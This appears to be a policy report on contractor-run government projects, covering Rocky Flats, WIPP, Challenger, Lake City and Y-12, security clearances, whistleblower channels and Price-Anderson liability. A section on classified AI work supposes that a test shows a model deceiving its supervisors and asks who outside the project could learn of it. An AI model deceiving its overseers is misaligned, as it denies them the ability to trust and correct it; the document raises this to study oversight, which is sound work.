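| Challenger, 1986 | Seven astronauts killed | Morton Thiokol or NASA | Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection, and NASA's top launch officials never heard it |
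| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014 | 21 people contaminated, nearly three years' closure | Contractors and federal officials at two sites | Each relied on checks by the others |
| Lake City ammunition plant, 2017 | One worker killed, four injured | Orbital ATK or the Army | A risky method had become routine |

### Rocky Flats

Plutonium can catch fire in air, and Rocky Flats had serious fires in 1957 and 1969, when Dow Chemical operated it. Neither fire ended production. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group, most people in the Denver area knew little about the plant until two scientists, Edward Martell and Stuart Poet, found plutonium outside it after the second fire. Rockwell International, an aerospace and defense company, took over the plant in 1975.

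Outside regulators began working there over the next two decades, but the plant's owner and operator resisted them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the plant $47,500 over leaking transformers and badly stored PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals. Rockwell and the Energy Department, which was supposed to oversee the contractor, both argued at first that the EPA could not take action against a federal agency's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste*.

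On June 6, 1989, FBI and EPA agents searched the plant after a two-year investigation. It was the first time the FBI had raided another federal agency, according to Colorado Newsline. The search warrant alleged that the plant had violated several environmental laws between 1980 and 1988 while Rockwell and federal officials falsely claimed it was complying.

The raid did not stop production, because a search warrant lets agents collect evidence but not close a factory. Plutonium work continued until November. In September Rockwell sued the government, saying its contract required it to break hazardous-waste law and that it feared criminal charges, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989). If the contract did require this, Rockwell could have gone to court, or refused to produce more waste, before the FBI arrived.

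The Energy Department replaced Rockwell with EG&G at the start of 1990. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) reported that EG&G had a process for finding and fixing safety problems, but that federal staff at the plant had identified potentially significant problems to resolve before plutonium work restarted. The plant's mission changed to cleanup in 1992, so the halt in plutonium work, which was supposed to be temporary, became permanent.

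Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten counts of breaking environmental laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The violations included contaminating groundwater and mishandling toxic and low-level radioactive waste, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. The Justice Department called the fine the second largest ever for an environmental crime. Environmentalists pointed out in Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* that it was smaller than the bonuses the government had paid Rockwell for running the plant. Neighbors also sued, and the plant's two main operators settled in 2016 for $375 million, according to Courthouse News. A later section covers who paid.

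The plea did not settle how far department officials had taken part. By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict three Energy Department managers, five from Rockwell, and both Rockwell and EG&G, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). They also wanted to criticize the EPA and Colorado's health department for failing to control the plant. But prosecutors had already been negotiating a plea with Rockwell for nine months, and they charged no individuals.

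The jurors wrote a report anyway, in which they accused the department, Rockwell and EG&G of running an "on-going criminal enterprise" and accused the department of conspiring with Rockwell (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992). One of their examples was the outdoor storage of thousands of blocks of waste mixed with cement.

The grand jury's report is much weaker evidence than a conviction, because a grand jury hears mainly the prosecution's evidence and no trial tested the accusations against the officials. But a House investigations panel also criticized the plea, concluding that prosecutors had been too quick to make a deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Rockwell later tried to get out of the agreement, after the government joined a whistleblower's lawsuit over billing at the plant. An appeals court held the company to it, the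 Los Angeles Times reported in *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*.

### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt bed about 2,150 feet under the New Mexico desert. On February 5, 2014, a truck hauling salt caught fire underground. All 86 workers there got out, and six went to the hospital for smoke inhalation. Energy Department investigators faulted the plant's current and previous operators for letting flammable material build up on the truck and for disabling its automatic fire suppression system.

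Nine days later, a chemical reaction burst a sealed drum of waste. The plant had suspended normal work after the fire, so nobody was underground, but the suspension could not stop the reaction. Some contaminated air escaped to the surface. Tests found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people, and trace amounts of plutonium and americium reached land outside the site, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015). The investigators concluded that the release to the surface was preventable.

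Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum in December 2013 with nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so they should be packed with a mineral absorbent such as clay, which doesn't burn. But the laboratory's written procedure called for an organic absorbent, and the workers used cat litter made from wheat. The mixture heated up until the drum failed.

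Responsibility for the drum was divided among several organizations.

| Organization | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Security | Ran the laboratory and was responsible for its waste |
| EnergySolutions | Repacked the drums as a subcontractor |
| Nuclear Waste Partnership | Ran the underground plant, and certified the laboratory's drums for disposal there |
| Los Alamos field office | Oversaw the laboratory for NNSA |
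| Carlsbad field office | Oversaw the underground plant and the national program that sent waste to it |

The laboratory's director could have stopped the packing, and the Carlsbad field office could have refused the drums. The packing crew could have objected too, but they were following an approved procedure. Once a drum was sealed, people later in the process had to rely mostly on paperwork to know what was in it.

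The first phase of the investigation criticized both federal staff and contractors at the underground plant, according to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*. The second phase, which also examined Los Alamos, again found failures by federal staff and contractors, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015). The investigators mainly faulted the laboratory for not following its hazardous-waste permit or the instructions from Carlsbad. They faulted the two field offices for not making sure that it did.

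Los Alamos was also working to a deadline. After a wildfire came close to its stored waste in 2011, the laboratory agreed with New Mexico to remove thousands of drums by June 2014. The deadline was a safety measure, since the drums were less secure above ground than in a salt bed. But it also gave managers a reason not to hold up shipments while someone checked the recipe.

The underground plant did not reopen until January 2017. In September 2014 the Energy Department had estimated that recovery would cost $242 million, not including a new ventilation system. GAO found in 2016 that the estimate for reopening had grown by about $64 million, and the Los Angeles Times calculated that year that the long-term cost could exceed $2 billion. The closure also left other weapons sites with nowhere to send this kind of waste.

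### Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. It made each booster in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. Cold rubber stiffens and takes longer to fill a gap. After a shuttle flew in January 1985 with O-rings at about 53°F, Thiokol's engineers found black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had passed the first one.

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected it to be about 26°F when Challenger launched the next morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns to NASA by telephone. The company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

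The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces testimony from many of the people on the call. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. So Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch just by sticking to its recommendation.

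Instead, Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and took about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to object. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot, until both felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision to recommend launching. They told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive.

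The engineers had no flight data below 53°F. In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its equipment was safe, so missing data would have been a reason to wait. During the call, NASA's managers instead wanted evidence that the cold would make the seals fail. Boisjoly could not say how likely that was, so the lack of data became a reason to launch.

Lund was used to defending the boosters' readiness to fly, but that evening he was trying to prove that they would not work. He testified that he did not notice this change until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them didn't.

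NASA's managers had some evidence for launching, but none of it came from a flight as cold as the one they were about to approve. Soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. O-rings had sealed at 30°F in a test device, though not in an actual booster joint.

Another contractor had a similar problem the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might hit the spacecraft. Its representative told NASA that the company could not assure a safe launch. NASA's managers did not take this as a clear objection. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but also criticized NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

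The NASA officials with the most authority over the launch never heard Thiokol's objection. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to pass it on. Late that night he and Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and talked about the ships that would recover the boosters, but not about the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference, and NASA officials told him it was not his concern.

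Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. A case study from the Online Ethics Center suggests that they feared losing their position as the only supplier of the boosters. Mason denied that NASA's comments had much effect on him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Boisjoly felt the pressure strongly but accepted that managers had the right to weigh an engineer's advice and decide.

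Whatever the managers' motives, the call was the last of many chances to stop. The Rogers Commission traced the problem to a faulty joint design that NASA and Thiokol came to treat as an acceptable risk. NASA formally restricted later launches after an O-ring failed in 1985, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger. Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's emphasis on Marshall's management and communications has dominated later accounts of the accident.

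### The Lake City explosion

On April 11, 2017, an explosion at the Army's Lake City plant in Missouri killed Lawrence Bass Jr., an experienced worker, and injured four others. Bass was using a spatula to remove tetrazene, an explosive used to ignite cartridges, from a metal container. Orbital ATK ran the plant for the Army with about 2,000 workers. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Army had 29 civilian employees and one soldier there to oversee the contract.

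Tetrazene becomes more dangerous as it dries. The plant tried to keep it between 15% and 35% water, but laboratory results took hours, so workers often handled a batch before anyone knew how wet it was. Kristina Sevy, a chemical engineer who arrived in 2015, spent months persuading her supervisors to buy a machine that could test a batch in 15 minutes. They installed it in late 2016, together with new drying equipment.

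Nobody had tested the batch that killed Bass. Sevy and another worker told investigators that the company had not finished writing the procedures for the new equipment. An internal company letter from December 2016 had warned that the process gave no immediate measure of moisture and that workers might dry the explosive too much. KCUR reported these details in *After Deadly Explosion At Lake City Munitions Plant, The Business Of War Proves Costly*, drawing on OSHA documents.

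OSHA found that workers had used the spatula for at least 15 years. The company did not know where it came from or whether it conducted electricity, which matters because static can set off tetrazene. The written procedure for that step did not mention the spatula. Sevy told investigators that for 30 years workers had been doing the same things Bass did.

The inquiry grew into three investigations after OSHA received an anonymous tip about a second, smaller explosion in July 2017 and also found that workers were exposed to lead dust. OSHA cited Orbital ATK for 11 serious violations and one lesser one, and proposed nearly $150,000 in fines. The company contested almost all the findings. OSHA reduced the severity of some citations, and the company agreed to pay about $103,000.

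OSHA had also fined the plant in 2008, 2011 and 2012, with the largest payment being $5,600. In the five years before the explosion, the plant's rate of injuries that kept workers off their normal duties was about 3.5 times the average at similar factories.

The exact cause of the explosion is still uncertain. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled it an accident and thought friction or impact was more likely to have triggered it than static, according to KCUR's *Lawsuit Links Fatal Lake City Munitions Plant Explosion To Lax Government Oversight*. Security video showed Bass doing nothing unusual.

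People also disagree about whether cost-cutting contributed. Orbital ATK had bid too low and expected to lose $373 million on its contract. Kent Holiday, who managed the plant until about three months before the explosion, said safety came first and some new machinery had made the work safer while costs fell. The injury rate was highest in 2014, the first full year of the contract, but that does not prove the contract caused the high rate.

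Bass's children sued the government for $20 million. They alleged that the Army had neglected its own safety reviews and should have noticed that the workers' method differed from the written procedure. The allegation is plausible, because anyone who watched the work with the procedure in hand could have seen the difference, but the complaint is only one side's account. After the explosion, the company stopped drying the tetrazene and aimed for 26% water. It also barred workers from touching a batch before testing it.

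### Why did the power to stop go unused?

The contractors had different financial reasons to continue. Rockwell earned bonuses at Rocky Flats. Orbital ATK had to absorb its own losses, so extra time spent on safety could make a bad contract worse. The official penalty at Lake City was tiny compared with the $65 million the company estimated it lost to production delays after the explosion. Even the risk of a loss that large had not led it to finish the new procedures first. NNSA responded more strongly at Los Alamos, cutting the contractor's fee for the year by about 90%, but it could do so only after the drum had burst.

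The government was also a customer that wanted the product. At Rocky Flats, the department that could have ordered a halt needed pits for warheads. NASA wanted to launch on schedule, and Mulloy objected that a 53°F limit might delay the flight until April. The government's demand for the product explains less about the waste plant, where the state regulator also wanted the drums moved quickly. The public record contains little evidence on whether the Army pressed for more ammunition at Lake City or failed to look closely.

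Divided contracts were the clearest cause of the failure at the waste plant. The Los Alamos crew did not run the underground plant that would receive the drum, whose contents the plant's staff had not chosen. A division between contractors also contributed to the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, where one company ran the plant and another guarded it. A related problem arose within NASA before the Challenger accident, when Marshall's managers treated the O-rings as a matter for their own center.

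The burden of proof mattered most at Challenger, where the engineers warned of the danger. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of the launch. If NASA had already adopted a 53°F minimum, the managers who wanted to launch would have had to justify an exception. The operating limits in a nuclear facility's safety basis work this way.

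A written rule helps only if it is correct and covers what people do. At Lake City, the written procedure left out the spatula. At Los Alamos, the procedure specified the wrong absorbent, and the workers who packed the drum followed it.

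## How do security clearances limit who can object?

Roger Boisjoly could object to the Challenger launch because he had seen the O-ring data. In classified work, the government controls who may see such data. An engineer needs a personal clearance, and the engineer's employer needs its own. An engineer who lacks either clearance will probably never learn enough to object.

### Clearances for people

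The Energy Department has two levels of clearance, Q and L. A Q clearance, roughly equivalent to Top Secret at the Pentagon, allows access to nuclear weapon designs and to large amounts of plutonium or bomb-grade uranium. An L clearance, roughly equivalent to Secret, covers less sensitive material. People with either clearance may see only what their work requires, a restriction known as need to know. For example, a chemist with a Q clearance can't read about a warhead project she doesn't work on just because she is concerned about its safety.

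A 1995 presidential order generally limits clearances to US citizens and requires officials to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024).

The contractor requests a clearance for its employee, but federal officials grant, suspend or revoke it. *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (eCFR, 2016) reprints the Energy Department's procedure, which is Part 710 of its regulations. When a local security director receives damaging information about an employee, the director first tries to resolve it, for example by talking to the employee. If that fails, the director recommends a suspension to a senior federal manager, who should decide within two working days. The department immediately tells the employer about a suspension. The suspended employee loses access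 to classified material and needs an escort to enter restricted areas.

The employee then receives a letter explaining the Department of Energy's doubts and has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge, who is a department attorney. The hearings cover contractor employees and job applicants as well as federal staff, according to the department's *Personnel Security Hearings*. The employee can bring witnesses and a lawyer but must pay for the lawyer.

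A judge in a security clearance case may not consider how losing the employee would affect the department's program. In 2013, when Los Alamos had only two full-time criticality analysts, a judge could not have counted that shortage in an analyst's favor.

Either side can appeal to a panel of three headquarters employees, whose decision is final. If the department relied on a secret witness or on classified records that the employee could not see, the Secretary of Energy can make the final decision instead. An employee who loses must wait at least a year before asking the department to reconsider, and must then have a job offer that requires a clearance and either new evidence or proof of reform.

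An employee whose clearance is suspended does not automatically lose the job. The contractor might assign unclassified work or put the employee on leave, but some plants have little unclassified work. If the contractor fires the employee, the employee may never get a hearing to answer the accusation, because the regulation requires the department to drop a case without a final decision once the person no longer needs a clearance.

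### Clearances for organizations

A facility clearance is the government's finding that an organization, rather than a person, may handle classified work. The Energy Department grants these clearances to its own contractors, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles most other companies. To get one, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified access, and its top managers generally need personal clearances.

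The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence by looking at who owns the company's shares, sits on its board and lends it money, and where its revenue comes from. A foreign investor does not necessarily disqualify a company. If the investor has a small stake, the company's board might formally resolve to keep the investor away from classified work. A foreign firm that owns the whole company might have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens.

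The agency that granted a company's clearance can suspend or revoke it, for example if the company failed to disclose a new foreign owner. A suspension typically blocks new classified contracts, while a revocation ends the company's access altogether. Its employees then lose access through that company, even if nobody doubts them personally.

The government can also stop a contractor's work by revoking its facility clearance, which does not require a finding of danger. But revocation would shut out the people who know the equipment best, and this could make an orderly shutdown harder.

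### Can a court restore a clearance?

Courts can rarely restore a clearance, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State where the Navy repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and illegal gun possession, had not disclosed two earlier convictions, and had a history of drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy fired him.

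Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the firing of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether it had followed the required procedures and whether it could have moved Egan to another job, but not whether it had good reason to deny the clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge officials' predictions about whether a person might reveal secrets.

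Justice Byron White argued in dissent that employees could now lose their jobs over false allegations without a hearing on the facts. Congress had created a separate procedure for national security firings that included a hearing within the agency, but the Navy had chosen not to use it.

Egan was a federal employee, but courts have applied the same reasoning to employees of defense contractors. Congress has some room to change this, because the Court said judges are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

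Judges disagree about how far *Egan* extends to constitutional claims. Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer of Chinese ancestry, lost his clearance and then his job after failing three polygraph tests. He had also admitted being a source for news articles about the FBI's polygraph practices. Lee alleged racial discrimination and retaliation for protected speech, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that *Egan* barred both his constitutional and employment-law claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court had let a fired CIA employee bring constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that *Webster* concerned the CIA director's legal power to fire people, whereas clearances fall within the President's own constitutional authority.

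Courts may still be able to review how the government investigates people for clearances. An earlier D.C. Circuit ruling allowed constitutional challenges to the "methods used to gather information" for clearance decisions, according to FEDweek, a publication for federal employees.

A newer case concerns the procedure for revoking a clearance. Mark Zaid, a lawyer, represents whistleblowers, including the one whose disclosures led to President Trump's first impeachment, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence announced on social media that she had revoked Zaid's clearance. On March 22, 2025, Trump sent agencies a list of people, including Zaid, whose access was "no longer in the national interest", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025).

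In December 2025 that court blocked the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid. Judge Amir Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against him for representing his clients and denied him any individual process. The judge said he was reviewing how the government had revoked the clearance, not whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported that the government said it would obey while it appealed, but did not rule out separate action by intelligence agencies against his clearance. The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal in May 2026 and had not ruled by June.

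Ali's distinction is easier to defend for Zaid's procedural claim than for his retaliation claim. A court can see that Zaid was denied a hearing without learning any secrets, but it has to examine the government's reasons to decide whether it retaliated, and Lee lost when he asked for something similar. Even a complete victory for Zaid might do little for contractor employees at the Energy Department, who can already request a hearing. Such a victory would help them more if a President tried to revoke their clearances directly.

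In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said retaliation had stalled his clearance. The court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). Under that view, the government could perhaps lose the protection of *Egan* by failing to raise it in time.

### The Oppenheimer case

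The best-known clearance case involved J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos during the Second World War. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved the program anyway.

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past ties to Communists and his dealings with security officers. But the Commission also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it. A three-member board heard the case for almost four weeks in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on June 29.

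The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance the day before his consulting contract was due to run out. It could have kept him away from secrets simply by not consulting him, but revoking his clearance also publicly discredited him as an adviser.

The Commission did have evidence unrelated to Oppenheimer's policy views. He admitted lying to wartime security officers about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. The majority said it relied on his character and associations, not his opinion of the hydrogen bomb.

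The hearing was still unfair. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to the Commission. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been one of Oppenheimer's main opponents over the hydrogen bomb. The board members read FBI files before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they could not see some of the documents the Commission's lawyer used to question him.

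In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing a flawed process that broke the Commission's own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967. After losing his clearance, he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which did not require one, but he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. A plant engineer whose whole career is in classified work would lose more than he did if their clearance were revoked.

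The department's current rules forbid officials from using the clearance process to retaliate or intimidate, and officials who do so can face discipline. But the rules still allow secret evidence in some circumstances, and *Egan* makes it hard for a court to check whether officials disliked an employee's views.

### Where can a contractor employee take a safety concern?

Suppose an engineer at a weapons plant thinks that a new process could cause an explosion, and that explaining why would reveal classified details. The engineer can tell a cleared supervisor or the field office. If neither acts, the engineer has several other ways to raise the concern.

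| Route | What it protects | Does it reach a revoked clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 708, the department's complaint procedure | The employee's job and pay | No, because it covers retaliation by contractors, not by the department |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712, a law covering most federal contractors | The employee's job and pay | Probably not |
| Inspector general | The employee's identity, in most cases | Partly: can investigate retaliation, but the clearance case continues |
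| Congress | The employee's right to inform lawmakers | No, though lawmakers can press the department or change the law |
| Differing professional opinion | An expert review of the technical question | No |

Under Part 708, an employee normally has 90 days to file a retaliation complaint. The employee must show that reporting the danger contributed to the punishment. The contractor can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the contractor loses, the department can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay.

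Under Section 4712, employees have longer to file a complaint, three years, and they file it with the agency's inspector general. The agency's head can order reinstatement. If the agency denies relief or takes too long, the employee can sue the contractor. The law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other problems. A similar law covers the Pentagon's contractors. Neither the Energy Department's procedure nor these laws let an employee give secrets to someone without a clearance, such as a newspaper reporter.

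A revoked clearance can also defeat an employee's claim over losing the job. The contractor can argue, often correctly, that it would have removed any employee who was no longer allowed into the building. The employee might reply that the contractor retaliated by reporting false information to federal security officials. This would be hard to prove, because contractors have a duty to report security concerns about their staff.

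Employees who think the department suspended a clearance in retaliation can complain to its inspector general. If they lose, they can appeal outside the department, to the Director of National Intelligence or the intelligence community's inspector general. But under Part 710, the complaint has "no impact" on the clearance case, so the department can revoke the clearance while the inspector general investigates. Congress passed a law in 2014 protecting employees from this kind of retaliation, but did not let courts review clearance decisions.

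Inspectors general have cleared investigators, so they are a practical choice for reporting a classified concern. They can recommend changes but cannot shut down a process. Members of Congress don't need clearances, though their staff do, and the engineer would have to find an office that can lawfully receive the details. A lawmaker who learns of the danger may be unable to discuss it publicly.

In a differing professional opinion, independent experts review the engineering dispute itself and a senior official decides it. This is the best-designed route for someone who wants the process fixed and has not suffered retaliation, but it disappeared from Fermilab's contract in August 2026.

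### The Y-12 break-in

People with clearances can also fail to act on a problem they all know about. Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores the country's bomb-grade uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, cut through its fences. They reached the outside wall of the uranium storage building, where they hung banners, splashed blood and hammered on the concrete.

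The fences had alarms, but the guards were used to false ones. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not immediately secure the scene.

B&W Y-12, which ran the plant, also maintained the cameras and alarms, while WSI Oak Ridge employed the guards. The guards depended on this equipment but could not order anyone to fix it, and B&W Y-12, which could fix it, did not have to patrol when it failed. The usual response to broken equipment was extra patrols, which made repairs seem less urgent.

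The Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, reported "troubling displays of ineptitude" that August in the response to the alarms. He also found poor communication, a backlog of repairs and too much reliance on temporary measures. Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog, but some told his investigators they believed they could no longer intervene because NNSA had decided to rely on its contractors' assurance systems.

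The guards, the plant's managers and the federal officials were all allowed to know about the broken equipment, so secrecy did not cause this failure. But secrecy probably made outside pressure less likely, because a plant cannot announce that its cameras don't work. After the break-in, the plant temporarily halted its nuclear operations. NNSA also put the guards under the plant's operator, which made one company responsible for both the guards and the cameras.

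### Clearances in AI work

Frontier AI companies developed under few of these restrictions. They hire internationally, raise money abroad and run their models in ordinary data centers. They will have to change these practices for their classified work.

In 2026 the Pentagon was planning for AI companies to train versions of their models on classified data. This goes further than letting an existing model answer questions on a classified network. A model can memorize parts of its training data, so the government might have to treat the resulting weights as classified. In that case, most of the people who built the original model could not examine the new version.

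Classified computing also needs secure facilities. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to companies, and the defense contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's computing platform in such facilities for intelligence and defense agencies. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), cleared staff have to run the hardware and keep it off the public internet. Leidos would handle accreditation and security design. The companies had not signed final agreements.

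If the plan goes ahead, an engineer who notices a dangerous result might work for CoreWeave, Leidos, the AI company or the agency. Each employer would need its own facility clearance, and need-to-know rules could keep their engineers from sharing findings with each other. Whistleblower protection would also depend on the customer, because Section 4712 excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies. Employees doing that work have separate channels, mainly through inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

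The citizenship requirement would exclude many researchers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of those educated in China have become US citizens, but many could not get a clearance. A company's best expert on a safety problem might be able to study the public model but not the classified one. OpenAI already has some cleared staff, and a later section covers their role.

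Foreign investment is easier to manage. Japan's SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, for example, but a company can often keep a minority shareholder away from classified work or put that work in a separate subsidiary.

The vetting system was also designed to protect secrets, but an AI company may need to restrict employees who never handle any. For example, an engineer who can copy the weights of a commercial model needs no clearance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with industry and government leaders, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities.

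For the national laboratories' work with companies, CSIS recommends verifying the identity of everyone who joins the proposed American Science Cloud, a shared system for scientific data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

The Energy Department tightened its rules on intelligence work in February 2026 with an order that replaced one from 1992. The order covers cyber intelligence, access by foreign nationals and programs to detect insider threats, according to GovWin's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026), an analysis for government suppliers. Contracting officers must add the order's requirements unchanged to management and operating contracts, but other contractors can negotiate them. Contractors must also pass the requirements on to their subcontractors.

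The order requires contractors to cooperate with inquiries by inspectors general and GAO, which could make a concerned employee's complaint more likely to lead to action. But it also requires them to take part in the insider threat programs, and an employee who collects files to document a safety problem can look a lot like one who plans to leak them.

### Who outside the project could learn of a dangerous result?

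Suppose a laboratory trains a model on classified data, and a test suggests that the model can deceive its supervisors. The laboratory's managers, the field office and the program's headquarters could all learn of the result, but they are all responsible for the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) likewise proposes reporting such results to the project's leadership, auditors and risk monitors.

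Outside the program, the department's inspector general and GAO could find out, though under the February order contractors give them information on a need-to-know basis. The relevant committees of Congress could ask or be told. The Safety Board could not investigate, because it oversees only nuclear facilities. A court would probably hear of the result only if someone sued. University researchers and the public would have no right to know.

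The company that supplied the original model might not find out either. If the flaw came from that model, millions of people could be using a public version with the same flaw, and the cleared employees who discovered it could not warn their uncleared colleagues.

Some results are kept secret for good reason. If a test showed that a model could design a new pathogen, publishing the details would spread the danger. But the government could often warn the company by telling it which behavior to test for, without disclosing the classified data that revealed the problem. The employee who found the problem could ask for such a warning, but officials with authority to declassify the information would decide whether to release it.

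## Who pays when a contractor-run project causes harm?

People harmed by a contractor-run project usually sue the contractor, which may then ask the government to reimburse it. Whether the government pays in the end depends mainly on whether the harm was nuclear and on what the government promised in the contract.

### Nuclear accidents

An indemnity is a government promise to pay claims against its contractor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Secretary of Energy must give one to anyone whose work for the department could cause a nuclear accident, unless a separate system for licensed reactors covers the work. This duty lasts until the end of 2065, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

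The indemnity is now worth up to $16,592,154,000 for each accident in the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023). That amount includes the contractor's approved legal costs. The limit for accidents abroad is $2 billion. If losses exceed the limit, the contractor owes nothing more and victims depend on Congress, which has promised to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" but has not set aside any money.

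The law defines a nuclear incident as an event that causes injury, illness, death, property damage or loss of use of property through the hazardous properties of nuclear material, such as its radioactivity, toxicity or explosiveness. If a forklift runs over a visitor in a plutonium building, that is not a nuclear incident, because the plutonium did not cause the injury.

The indemnity protects anyone legally liable for the accident, including subcontractors and suppliers, such as a company that sold the laboratory a faulty valve. It does not cover workers' compensation claims by employees at the site or harm from an act of war.

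The indemnity covers contractors even for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. In the 1980s Congress considered making contractors repay the government in such cases, but in 1988 it let the department fine them instead. It also barred courts from awarding punitive damages against an indemnified contractor.

The owners of commercial reactors have a similar ceiling but pay for the coverage themselves. After an accident, the plant's own insurance would pay up to $500 million. The owners of all 95 covered reactors would then contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, for a total of about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Energy Department contractors pay nothing into such a pool, so taxpayers would pay for an accident at a weapons plant.

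### Who paid for Rocky Flats?

In 1990 people who owned land near Rocky Flats sued its former operators, Dow and Rockwell, over plutonium contamination. The suit covered up to 13,000 landowners, according to Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008).

The case took fifteen years to reach a jury, which found for the landowners. The trial judge approved about $177 million for their losses, $200 million in punitive damages and $549 million in interest. The interest, which compensated for the delay, made up most of the total. Punitive damages were possible because the companies had operated the plant mainly before the 1988 ban.

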